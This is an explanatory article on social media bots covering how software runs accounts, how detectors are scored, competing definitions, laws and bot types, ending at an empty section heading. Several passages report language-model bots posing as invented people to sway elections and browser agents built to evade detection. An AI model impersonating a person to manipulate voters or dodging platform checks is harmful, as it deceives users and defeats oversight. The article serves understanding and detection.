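# Social media bots: what counts as one, and how well they can be detected

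## Automated accounts and the measures used to judge detection

A social media bot is an account on a platform such as X (formerly Twitter), Facebook or Instagram that software runs, wholly or partly, in place of a person. The software may post a weather forecast every morning, repost everything a certain politician writes, follow thousands of strangers, or reply to posts with text from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Some operators state that their account is automated, while others present it as a person, with a name, a face and a home town. Bot detection means telling these accounts apart from accounts that people run themselves, usually without access to the operator's computer. Researchers, platforms and lawmakers define bots differently, and for now this section uses the broad definition above. An account that a person and a program share is called a cyborg,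 and a set of bots under one operator is called a botnet.

### How software runs an account

Each action a user takes on a social platform, such as publishing text or following an account, reaches the platform's servers as a request from a device. A person makes the request by tapping a screen, while a program can make it in two ways.

The official way to automate an account is through the platform's API (application programming interface), a channel that the platform opens to other people's software. A developer registers a program with the platform and receives credentials, which work roughly like a password. The account's owner then authorises the program to act for the account. The program can send requests to read as well as write, up to a limit that the platform sets. At the US Geological Survey, for example, a developer wrote code that requested Twitter posts containing "earthquake"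 or words like "terremoto" and stored them in a database, from which scientists could map where people had felt the ground move (USGS, 2011).

Since each request carries credentials, the platform can tell that software is making it and can set conditions. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, a bot may post from a weather feed but may not like anything, and a bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval first. X's developer guidelines also require an "Automated" label on the profile and the operator's name in the biography. Since February 2026, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026), the API has let a program reply only to authors who have mentioned or quoted its account.

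The other way is for a program to operate the ordinary website or app. It opens the page, finds the text box, types and clicks, as a person would. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tests three ready-made tools for this: Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. These scripts follow fixed instructions and tend to break when the page changes. Newer browser agents, which *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes as systems that use a language model to interpret a page and carry out multi-step tasks, can work from an instruction in plain words. X forbids all scripting of its website, on penalty of permanent suspension. The ban is hard to enforce because the requests come from a browser, as a person's do, and all the open-source agents that *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* examines have features for avoiding detection.

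Making a bot no longer takes much skill. In the late 2000s, it took a competent programmer willing to dig through each platform's documentation. *Bots, elections, and social media* (Ferrara, 2019) reports that by then some simple bots needed no code, and most of the available Twitter tools could run on rented cloud servers. A later survey, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022), lists what 60 free bot-making programs could typically do: search for users and keywords, follow, like, post, repost and reply. They could also pause, partly to stay within the API's limits and partly to imitate a human sleep schedule.

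The European–Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC), a not-for-profit body in France, launched a harmless bot called @LastQuake in 2012, and *A social bot in support of crisis communication* (2023) describes how it worked over its first ten years. When people feel shaking, many of them immediately open the centre's website or phone app. The centre's software detects this jump in traffic, which appears 12 to 120 seconds after the earthquake, and publishes a first post with the place and the word "earthquake" in English and the local language. Over the next 90 minutes it adds the measured location and maps of what witnesses report. After the destructive Nepal earthquake of 2015, it sent 42 posts automatically in that time. Staff also answer questions by hand from the same account, so @LastQuake is strictly a cyborg. A second account, @EMSC, is fully automated and reports every earthquake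 the centre locates, 50,000 to 70,000 a year, which at one post each is roughly 140 to 190 posts a day. Its posting rate makes it easy for anyone to identify as a bot, and it does not deceive people.

The deceptive case is a Russian bot farm, meaning software for creating and running false personas in bulk. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to the farm. Affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used its program, Meliorator, on X, and the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how it works. The operator picks a type of persona, and the software fills in whatever the operator leaves blank, including location, politics and life story, then registers the account. The control panel lists these identities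 in a tab called "souls". A second tab, "thoughts", contains ready-made actions that one or more souls can perform, such as liking or reposting a post, or commenting on it with a video or link. One persona posed as a resident of Minneapolis and posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as "gifts" from Russian forces.

The Meliorator accounts came in three kinds. Some had full profiles, often with an AI-generated photograph, and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The third kind, which the FBI considered the most convincing, drew on data gathered by a web crawler, built up followers through heavy activity and then repeated other accounts' disinformation. A method that looks for signs of automation in posts would have very little text to analyze from the second kind, and the other two have no sign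 as obvious as @EMSC's posting rate to distinguish them from enthusiastic people.

### From spam to AI-written replies

The first bots did small jobs such as reposting from a fixed list of sources, and the trouble they caused was mostly spam and phishing. People began using bots in politics around 2010. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) describes how bots in the 2010 US midterm elections supported some candidates and smeared others with thousands of tweets that pointed to fake news sites. In 2014 a group at Indiana University opened the first public detector for Twitter, *Bot or Not?* (later Botometer), and in 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest to find bots in anti-vaccination campaigns. Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election then led to a Senate investigation and much more research. In 2019 Ferrara warned that GPT-2,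 an early language model, made it easy to program bots that write genuine-looking short posts.

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Its head of product, Nikita Bier, objected to the use of AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop". A month later X reported a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to China. About 200 of them were posting against AI data centres, and X did not explain what the rest were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. In October X added a check on whether a person is running a suspect profile, as Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026).

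People want to detect bots for different reasons. Platforms need to enforce their rules without losing customers, and according to Ferrara and colleagues, they would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user by mistake. Researchers who study opinion through posts need to know how many of the accounts belong to people. Advertisers pay for human attention, but bots can inflate an account's apparent audience and distort measures based on social media activity, including television ratings. Users mostly want to know whether they are dealing with a person. One user, replying to X's July announcement, thought that millions of automated accounts remained and asked for a quick way to flag them.

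### The steps of the job

Detecting bots and acting on the results takes six steps. The first is to define what counts as a bot. The second is to collect accounts and label each one "bot" or "human"; everyone afterwards treats these labels as true. The third is to run a detector, a program that judges from an account's data whether it is a bot. Most detectors combine features, which are measurable properties such as posts per day or account age, into a bot score, where a higher score means more bot-like. Some instead look for groups of accounts that act alike. The fourth step is to check the scores against labelled accounts that the detector has not seen before. The fifth is to estimate the prevalence of bots, meaning their true share of a platform or conversation. The last is to mark the account, limit its reach, suspend it or leave it alone.

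Flaws in the labelled data carry over to the detector and to any count that relies on it. If the labelled bots are all spam accounts that post the same link every few minutes, a detector trained on them will probably miss the man from Minneapolis, and the count will leave him out.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the other 900 belong to people. A detector scores each account, and its user sets a threshold score above which an account counts as a bot. The detector flags 125 accounts, of which 80 are bots and 45 belong to people.

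| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

In this example, a detector checks 100 bots and 900 humans, and flags 80 of the bots and 45 of the humans. Recall is the share of all bots that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all humans that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The last two are easy to confuse because the same 45 people count in both. A user who hears of "a 5% error rate" may conclude that a flagged account is 95% certain to be a bot, when 36% of the flagged accounts here belong to people.

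Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly, can be high even when a detector finds no bots. In this example it is 93.5% (935 of 1,000 accounts), but a program that labelled every account human would still reach 90%, because 900 of the accounts are human.

Whoever runs a detector chooses its threshold, and a stricter one wrongly flags fewer humans but misses more bots. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the number of wrongly flagged humans from 45 to 9 and the number of bots found from 80 to 60. The false positive rate falls to 1% and precision rises to 87% (60 of 69), but the detector misses 40 bots instead of 20. A platform that suspends accounts automatically would probably prefer the stricter threshold. A researcher who only wants to remove bots from a dataset could accept the looser one, unless the 45 wrongly removed humans have something in common, such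 as posting the most about the election under study.

Precision also depends on how common bots are among the accounts a detector examines. In the next table, recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, and only the number of bots among the 10,000 accounts changes.

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
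| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |

With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). As *p* shrinks, *f*(1 − *p*) comes to exceed *rp*, because a small percentage of a very large number of humans is more than nearly all of a small number of bots. Precision therefore falls between the top and bottom rows even though the detector is the same. This matters because developers often test on collections with similar numbers of bots and humans. *Bot or Not?*, for example, describes a detector trained on 15 thousand examples of each.

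The same arithmetic applies to the advertised accuracy of real tools. The makers of *Tweet Bot or Not*, a public detector listed in Ferrara's 2022 survey, report an accuracy of 93.53% on bots and 95.32% on other accounts. If those figures mean a recall of 93.53% and a false positive rate of 4.68%, then among 10,000 accounts with 100 bots the tool would flag about 94 bots and 463 other accounts. About 17% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

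Developers often report AUC (area under the curve), a single number that does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can go with low precision because AUC always compares one bot with one human, however rare bots are in the population. If the detector in the example gave only two scores, high to the accounts it flags and low to the rest, its AUC would be 0.875 (counting a tie as half a win) in every row of the table, even though precision falls from 94% to 14%.

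Estimates of the share of accounts that are bots are also less accurate when bots are rare. In the original example, where 10% of accounts are bots, the detector flags 12.5%, which is not far off. When 1% are bots, it flags 5.75%, nearly six times the true share, so a newspaper that printed the raw figure would badly mislead its readers.

The example also depends on knowing which 100 accounts are bots. On a real platform there are only labels, and researchers who have checked detectors on real accounts have still found large errors. If a labeller marks @LastQuake as human because staff answer questions there, a detector that flags it as a bot produces a false positive. Whether the detector was wrong depends on what the labeller meant by "bot".

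## Choosing a definition of a bot

Labellers need a definition of "bot" to classify @LastQuake, or any other account, consistently, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Automation*, a Social Science Research Council review of work on automated accounts, points out that the lack of an agreed definition makes findings from different projects hard to compare. Nearly everyone accepts that software must control the account to some degree, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the account must also pose as a person, do harm or interact with others.

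### Ng and Carley's definition

In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) set out to write a general definition because many earlier ones suited only the event being studied. They searched Google Scholar and Google for "social media bot" and picked the more relevant and widely cited results by hand. Their list has 18 academic definitions, published between 2016 and 2024, and six from companies and US government agencies.

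Twenty-three definitions of a bot were checked for six components: automation, imitation of people, creation of content, distribution of content, communication and relationships. No definition has all six, and nine have only one. The academic definitions also conflict. Five require the account to imitate or impersonate people, four explicitly include partly automated accounts, and two define bots as malicious.

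Each part of Ng and Carley's own definition of a bot corresponds to one of the three elements they identify in a social media platform: users, content and relationships. Users are the accounts, content is what they produce, and relationships come from interactions among users and posts.

For users, a bot is "an automated account that carries out a series of mechanics", where mechanics are the actions a platform allows. This definition covers any method of automation, including a program that posts from a fixed list and one that runs on a language model.

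For content, the mechanics are creation, distribution and collection. A bot may write posts in bulk, pass on news (true or false), or download other people's posts. The abstract has "collection" where the body of the paper has "collection and processing". The longer phrase also covers a program that analyses what it has gathered, for instance to measure the mood of a debate.

The mechanics for relationships are formation and dissolution. An account forms a relationship when it follows, reposts or mentions someone. Dissolution here means driving people out of a community, rather than unfollowing them. For example, bots may spread hate until members leave. A bot need not do all of these things, and the combination it performs determines its type.

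Ng and Carley deliberately leave intent out of their definition. Many earlier definitions describe bots as malicious, but they object that the same technology serves good and bad ends. Their own data include @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information during the pandemic. They consider the algorithm itself neutral, and argue that its behaviour has the same characteristics whatever its operator wants. They also note that some bots switched sides on vaccination during the pandemic, and that others move between harmless and extremist posts. If harm were part of the definition, such an account could stop counting as a bot when its posts became harmless, even though the same program still ran it.

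One weakness of Ng and Carley's definition is that it sets no minimum amount of automation. They write that a person who uses a bot to help with bulk posting or collecting turns the account into a cyborg, but they do not settle whether a cyborg is also a bot. For their measurements, they ran BotHunter, a detector that gives each account a score from 0 to 1 estimating the probability that it is a bot, and counted every account above 0.7 as a bot. Their figure of about 20% bots therefore includes all accounts that scored above 0.7, whether or not they meet the written definition.

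The other weak point is the word "collection". None of the earlier definitions on their list mentions collecting data, and adding it brings in the scraper, a program that downloads posts in bulk. Under this definition, an account that logs in and copies thousands of posts a day but never posts, likes or follows is a bot. Other users would not notice it, and a detector that examines an account's posts would have none to examine. A scraper that reads public pages without logging in does the same job but falls outside the definition because it has no account.

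### What researchers disagree about

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts every account that is totally or partially automated as a bot. It includes partially automated accounts, or cyborgs, because the person behind one can step in when needed to avoid detection, and a definition that required full automation would exclude them.

Such a rule is hard to apply to accounts that are only partly automated. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, ask whether a person who schedules posts with Tweetdeck, a tool Twitter owned, is a cyborg, and how to classify a news organisation such as the BBC if its account posts automatically with occasional human oversight. They conclude that the boundaries between bots, cyborgs and fake accounts run by hand depend on a threshold of automation that nobody has determined. Lopez-Joya,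 Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring social bots*, use a definition under which an account must be "automated enough" to produce content or interact with other accounts, but it does not specify how much automation is enough. The California Legislature set a high threshold in *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, which requires "all or substantially all" of an account's actions or posts to come from something other than a person.

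An account can also be automated only some of the time. The Social Science Research Council describes attacks on Twitter's trending topics in Turkey in which software briefly took over real people's compromised accounts without the owners noticing. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention volunteers in the 2017 UK general election who let software post from their own profiles. A single label for such an account will be wrong some of the time. Cresci and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous score for the degree of automation in place of a yes-or-no label.

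**Some definitions require the account to pose as a person.** In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara and colleagues define a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people while trying to emulate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. Many social scientists have adopted some version of this definition. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, security researchers writing about "socialbots" (one word) from 2011 went further, treating the account as an adversary that uses a fabricated identity to infiltrate real networks of users.

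Those who require a bot to imitate a person can reply that detection exists because of deception, since people can recognise an account such as @EMSC as automated without a detector. Ng and Carley answer that programmers build some bots to imitate people and others for different purposes, and that people sometimes imitate bots, which makes resemblance an unstable test. Requiring imitation also means that an account stops being a bot when its operator adds X's "Automated" label to its profile, even if its code stays the same.

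**Whether a bot must be malicious.** Some researchers limit their scope to harmful accounts. *Social Bots* (2023), a chapter by the team behind the detector Botometer, covers only malicious social bots because its subject is manipulation. Others make harm part of the definition. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) defines a social bot as an account that pretends to be a human user and that a malicious actor operates automatically to manipulate public opinion. Under this definition, automation is necessary but not sufficient.

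Gorwa and Guilbeault separate three questions that this definition combines: how an account works, what it does, and what its operator uses it for. They consider use arguably the most important question for policy, but they warn against using it to decide which accounts are bots. Governments have already dismissed dissidents as "bots" or "trolls", and a vague definition would let a platform remove nearly any account whose politics it disliked. Whether an account does harm is also a poor indicator of whether it is automated. Journalists used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably for the work of the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers. In Polish, many people use the two words for any manipulation, automated or not. One researcher called accounts he was running by hand "bots". Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer "sockpuppet"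 for a fake identity under manual control.

Definitions differ on whether a bot must interact with people. Ferrara and colleagues require it. Lopez-Joya and colleagues accept an account that either posts or interacts, and Ng and Carley accept one that only collects data. Gorwa and Guilbeault argue that if the concern is deception, a program that never communicates with users belongs in a different category, even if it collects a lot of data.

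The distinction affects widely quoted statistics. Private companies have estimated that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but Gorwa and Guilbeault found that these bots were crawlers and scrapers, such as those that index pages for search engines, which don't run social media accounts. Ng and Carley confuse the two kinds of bot when they attribute more than half of internet traffic in 2023 to social media bots.

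### Objective criteria or a deceptive manipulator

Cresci and colleagues ask researchers to favour definitions based on objective characteristics, such as the use of automation, over subjective ones. They also ask them to state the definition openly and apply it consistently to every account. Their main counterexample is Gallwitz and Kreil, whom they accuse of changing criteria within one study without publishing any labelling rules. They say the pair labelled accounts as human even when they automatically posted news headlines or cross-posted through apps, and treated suspended accounts differently from one analysis to the next.

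Gallwitz and Kreil do explain some of these decisions. When a local branch of the CDU, Germany's conservative party, often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter using the "Tweet" button on those sites, Gallwitz and Kreil call this a normal use of the platform that has nothing to do with social bots. They acknowledge that a feed of Dutch research jobs and an account that reposted everything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy were both automated, but they do not count them as social bots because neither pretended to be a person or tried to sway anyone. They add that the exact definition hardly matters for their results, because most of the accounts they inspected showed no automation.

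The narrow definition, which counts only automated accounts with malicious operators, is close to what the public fears. A newspaper reader who learns that bots make up a tenth of an election debate is likely to picture covert propaganda, and will be badly misled if most of those bots are job feeds and scheduled posts. But the narrow definition is much harder to apply. Automation is a fact about the account itself, even if outsiders often cannot observe it, while malice depends on who the operator is. The Social Science Research Council notes that researchers usually cannot establish this from public data. If a study using the narrow definition finds no social bots, there may be none, or the researchers may have been unable to identify the operators.

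Automation is the better starting point for labelling accounts. A researcher can first record whether an account is automated, then note separately whether it deceives people and whether it does harm. Anyone interested only in covert manipulators can then select those accounts. If a single label combines all three facts, they can't be separated afterwards.

### Eight accounts under four definitions

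The following accounts are invented, though each resembles a common kind:

- The news feed posts every headline from a newspaper's website under the newspaper's name.
- The scheduled poster is a person who writes a week's posts on Sunday and lets a program publish them.
- The cross-poster is a person whose Instagram photographs appear on X automatically.
- The cyborg belongs to a campaign volunteer. Software reposts the candidate all day under the volunteer's real name, and the volunteer writes replies in the evening.
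- The paid troll is an employee who types propaganda by hand under a false name.
- The silent scraper logs in and stores posts but never publishes or follows anything.
- The AI agent is a language model that argues about an election under an invented person's name, for a client who wants to sway votes.
- The AI paster is a person who asks a chatbot for text and pastes it into their own account.

| Account | Cresci and colleagues | Ng and Carley | California | Gallwitz and Kreil |
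|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled poster | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Cross-poster | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Cyborg | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Paid troll | No | No | No | No |
| Silent scraper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI paster | No | No | No | No |
| **Bots counted** | **6** | **3 to 6** | **3** | **1** |

The three unclear cases are all partly automated, and Ng and Carley do not say how much automation makes an account a bot. Lopez-Joya and colleagues' definition would exclude the silent scraper, because it neither posts nor interacts, but the same three cases would still depend on a judgement about what is "enough". Ferrara and colleagues' definition would count only the AI agent here, and would still count it if it argued about football without a client. Gallwitz and Kreil's definition would not count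 it in that case.

Neither the paid troll nor the AI paster is a bot under any of the four definitions. The troll may still do more damage than the other seven accounts combined, and the AI paster's text may be identical to what the AI agent would have written. A detector that relies on signs of machine-written text could easily flag the AI paster, which would be a false positive under all four definitions.

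These differences grow when some kinds of account are more common than others. Suppose the 1,000 followers of a political party include 60 scheduled posters, 40 cross-posters, 20 news feeds, 15 cyborgs, 10 deceptive AI agents and 5 silent scrapers. Even if every account is correctly identified, the number of bots depends on the definition. Cresci and colleagues' definition gives 150 bots, or 15%. California's gives 35, or 3.5%, and Gallwitz and Kreil's gives 10, or 1%. Ng and Carley's gives anything from 3.5% to 15%, depending on how the reader treats partial automation.

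### Definitions in law and platform rules

Lawmakers face the same choices, but they can put some of the conditions in the offence instead of the definition. California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, defines a bot by automation alone. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about what it is communicating, if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The newspaper's feed is therefore a legal bot. Early proposals were broader. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, bills in California and the US Senate in 2018 would have made platforms label all bot accounts.

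In its definition of a bot, the California Legislature counted companies and governments as persons, so a company could argue that everything its software posts is "the result of a person". California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed this gap by replacing "person" with "human being". It would also have limited bots to accounts or applications that a reasonable person could believe to be human, added those whose posts generative AI produces, and required disclosure whatever the bot's purpose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025), the changes were needed because legislators in 2018 had worried about commercial and political deception, and generative AI had since made convincing impersonation possible in many other settings. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but a Senate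 committee held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

California has since defined customer service chatbots by their use. A September 2026 law bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting such a chatbot as human (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It defines the chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies for customer service, whether or not the system has a social media account.

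Germany's Medienstaatsvertrag (State Media Treaty), in force since November 2020, requires whoever runs a social network account to label posts that a program creates automatically if the account appears to be meant for a natural person's use. The rule covers an AI agent with an invented name but not a feed that plainly belongs to a newspaper. Posts count as automatically created even when the program only sends ready-made text, so the duty might also apply to someone who schedules posts and is not a bot under California's law.

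The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and its duty most relevant to bots falls on the companies that provide them. Article 50(1) requires providers of chatbots, AI agents and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are interacting with AI (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes a narrow exception where this is obvious. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists four conditions for the duty to apply: the program must be an AI system as the Act defines one, its provider must intend it to interact with people, it must actually do so, and the communication must be direct. The AI agent in the table meets all four. The silent scraper fails because it interacts with nobody, and a news feed that copies headlines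 by a fixed rule probably is not an AI system.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, left it in place, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A separate duty requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the marking duty took effect on the same date for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Of the two duties, the marking duty is the one relevant to the AI paster, because the chatbot's provider must mark the text even though a person publishes it.

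X's automation rules, by contrast, regulate individual actions and how a program accesses the platform. The silent scraper breaks these rules if it scripts the website, but it could legitimately read the same posts through the API. The paid troll breaks no automation rule. When X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, it used another definition of a bot, AI that engages with users unsupervised, so that number cannot be compared directly with a researcher's count of automated accounts.

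## Types of automated account

If automation makes an account a bot, then bots are a very mixed group. The earthquake feed @EMSC, a scraper that never posts and a paid-for follower of a politician can all run on software, but a sign that identifies one would rarely help to find the others. Several classifications divide bots up, each for a different purpose.

### Ways of sorting bots

Gorwa and Guilbeault sort bots by structure, function and use because each bears on a different decision. Structure matters for designing technical barriers. In 2018 most of the Twitter bots on sale seemed to rely on the public API, so Gorwa and Guilbeault expected tighter API rules to reduce bot activity considerably. Function helps lawmakers write rules that cover covert accounts but not a chatbot that books restaurant tables. Whether a platform ought to tolerate an account depends on its use. Twitter once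 removed ImpostorBuster, a bot that fought antisemitism, after hostile users flagged it. The company apparently acted for a structural reason, such as the bot exceeding a rate limit, without considering the bot's purpose.

*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviews 103 papers and classifies bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by how closely they imitate a person (highly, or little to not at all). An earthquake-warning bot is benign and imitates nobody. An astroturfing bot, which poses as one of many ordinary supporters of a campaign that a single organisation runs, is malicious and highly imitative. The paper reserves the term "social bot" for accounts with high imitation. The classification works well for reviewing the literature, and it showed that few papers dealt with harmless bots that act like people, either because such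 bots are rare or because they interest researchers less. It is less useful for detection, since intent leaves no direct record on the platform.

Ng and Carley name types of bot by the actions an account performs, which leave a record. They define a bridging bot as an account that forms links between two communities and handles no content. However, their examples include political commentators who aggregate information and accounts that spread material to stir up anger between social groups. Both handle content, so Ng and Carley apply the name more loosely than they define it.

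Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, derived their categories from data, whereas the schemes above use categories chosen in advance. They used an algorithm to group 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots into 18 types, based on 23 features such as the time between posts and the range of vocabulary. Some types centre on a subject, such as gaming or politics, and others on behaviour, such as replying only when a user calls the bot. The groups overlap a good deal. Their average silhouette score was 0.245, where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups and about 0 would mean groups that run into each other. The sample also leans heavily towards helpful bots, because an account needed at least ten user votes to be included and covert bots may disappear before they collect that many.

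### Types and the traces they leave

Detecting a type of automated account depends on the signs of automation it leaves in the data. The last column of the table lists people whose ordinary behaviour could produce the same signs.

| Type | What it does | Main trace | People who may look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared utility bot | Posts updates or answers commands | A label in the profile; replies to fixed triggers | Hardly anyone |
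| Fake follower | Raises another account's follower count | Follows many accounts, has few followers, rarely posts | People who only read |
| Spambot | Sends one message to many users | Bursts of near-identical posts | Shops advertising a sale |
| Amplifier | Reposts chosen accounts or keywords | Mostly reposts, often at the same moments as other accounts | Devoted fans |
| Replier | Answers strangers' posts | Few or no posts of its own | People who enjoy arguing |
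| Scraper | Collects posts and profiles | A very large number of page requests | Recruiters who browse all day |
| Cyborg | Shares an account with a person | Some actions fit a program's pattern and others do not | Several employees sharing one account |
| AI agent | Reads and writes through a language model | Activity at regular intervals, if it runs on a schedule | People who schedule posts |

Declared utility bots are the easiest to find. Their profiles state that they are bots and often name the maker. *Broker Bots*, a 2014 study of automated activity on Twitter, calls them "explicit" for that reason. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, or roughly 150,000 a day. Other Reddit bots respond when a user types a command or the bot's name, so an observer could recognise them even without a label.

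Fake followers do almost nothing that other users would notice. According to Ng and Carley, bots inflated politicians' follower counts during the 2011 Arab uprisings, and *Fame for sale* (2015) mentions similar press reports about the main candidates before Italy's 2013 election. *DECIFE* (2021) describes an older tool that checked the ratio of accounts followed to followers, along with repeated spam phrases and repost counts. *What They Do in Shadows* (2014) reports that, besides invented accounts, sellers supply accounts they control through malware or stolen passwords, and the accounts of customers who join a network and follow one another for some reward. A hijacked account keeps its owner's friends and old posts, so its ratio may look normal, and the customers' accounts are run by real people.

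Spambots only work if people see them. Stieglitz and colleagues describe them as publishing many nearly identical messages in a short time, which makes them obvious to a human reader. Their messages are not always advertising. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that when Russian activists discussed their presidential election on Twitter in 2011, bots flooded the hashtags to drown them out.

An amplifier increases the reach of posts that others wrote. According to TechRadar, the 200,000-account farm that X reported in August 2026 did some of this, boosting posts by real Americans. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had four students label 3,535 accounts by hand. The bots reposted 2.2 times as much as the humans, but among accounts with more than nine million followers, the humans reposted about one and a half times as much as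 the bots. A detector that relied on repost counts would therefore flag some celebrities. The pattern of links between accounts is more informative. In political debates, Ng and Carley found star-shaped networks, in which a few core bots write the material and the bots around them repost it.

Repliers comment under other people's posts to reach those people's audiences. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to real users in the voice of American conservatives. The accounts attacked Republicans during primaries and Democrats in general elections. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that they had posted more than 130,000 times since January of that year, always as replies, and that they also commented on sport to seem legitimate. Posting speed can be a better clue than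 wording. In another US network on X, covered by the news site The Insider, a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a person, and about 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024.

Scrapers are a problem mainly for the platform, because outsiders cannot see which pages an account opens. LinkedIn sued the software company ProAPIs and a partner firm in October 2025, alleging that they had created millions of fake accounts to collect members' data. The case ended in September 2026 with a court order requiring the firms to stop scraping (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). ProAPIs states that it offers no tools for scraping LinkedIn. According to LinkedIn, it usually blocked each fake profile within hours, but this did not stop the copying, because a profile could copy hundreds of others in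 that time and the firms opened hundreds or thousands of new ones a day.

### Thirty bots with human writers

Cyborgs range from a celebrity whose staff use scheduling software to a fake persona whose operator occasionally types a reply. In Gilani and colleagues' study, students labelled 25 of the 50 most-followed accounts in the sample as bots, and noted that large organisations such as CNN ran accounts of this kind. The students relied partly on which apps had published each account's posts. Gorwa and Guilbeault warn that any human involvement can mislead a detector that uses account features.

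*Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with the German television station Pro7. The researchers ran the same program on 30 fake Twitter profiles, each with its own settings for sleeping hours, activity and topics of interest. The program randomly varied the timing of every action. It followed people who were posting about the chosen topics and unfollowed anyone who had not followed back within about a day. It also posted and reposted from a database. People wrote the new posts, because in 2017 software that could write them convincingly would have cost far more than everything else in the project. Setting up the accounts was more tedious than writing the program, which took less than two days.

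After two days of setup and testing, the bots ran for eight days and gained about 1,350 followers. They then promoted two humorous hashtags, which briefly entered Germany's top 100 topics without becoming a real trend. Many human followers had believed the profiles were real, and their reactions ranged from amusement to anger when the team revealed the experiment. The bots fooled people fairly easily, but the experiment offers little evidence that they could steer a national conversation.

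The team then submitted the accounts to BotOrNot (later Botometer), which gave the 27 accounts that had stayed active scores between 37% and 60%, with an average of 48%. A threshold of 50% would have caught 11 of the 27, a recall of 41%, and a threshold above 60% would have caught none.

For comparison, Grimme and colleagues also scored about 1,200 accounts from a random sample of one day's Twitter traffic, and a separate German sample. Their bots scored significantly higher as a group than both samples, but this would not have helped someone judge a single suspicious account, since only the team knew which accounts belonged to the group. The bots did not differ significantly from ordinary German accounts on friendships, network and timing, which the software controlled. They did stand out on profile data, probably because the accounts were so new, and on language, which people had written.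 The team suspected that slang in the hashtag campaign had raised the language score.

Software chose whom this account followed and when it acted, while people chose the words, so the question of how automated it was has no single answer. Cresci and colleagues' continuous score would put it somewhere in the middle, and would give the same score to an account whose volunteer owner types replies in the evening while software reposts all day. Recording who controls each task would distinguish the two accounts.

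### AI agents and the people behind them

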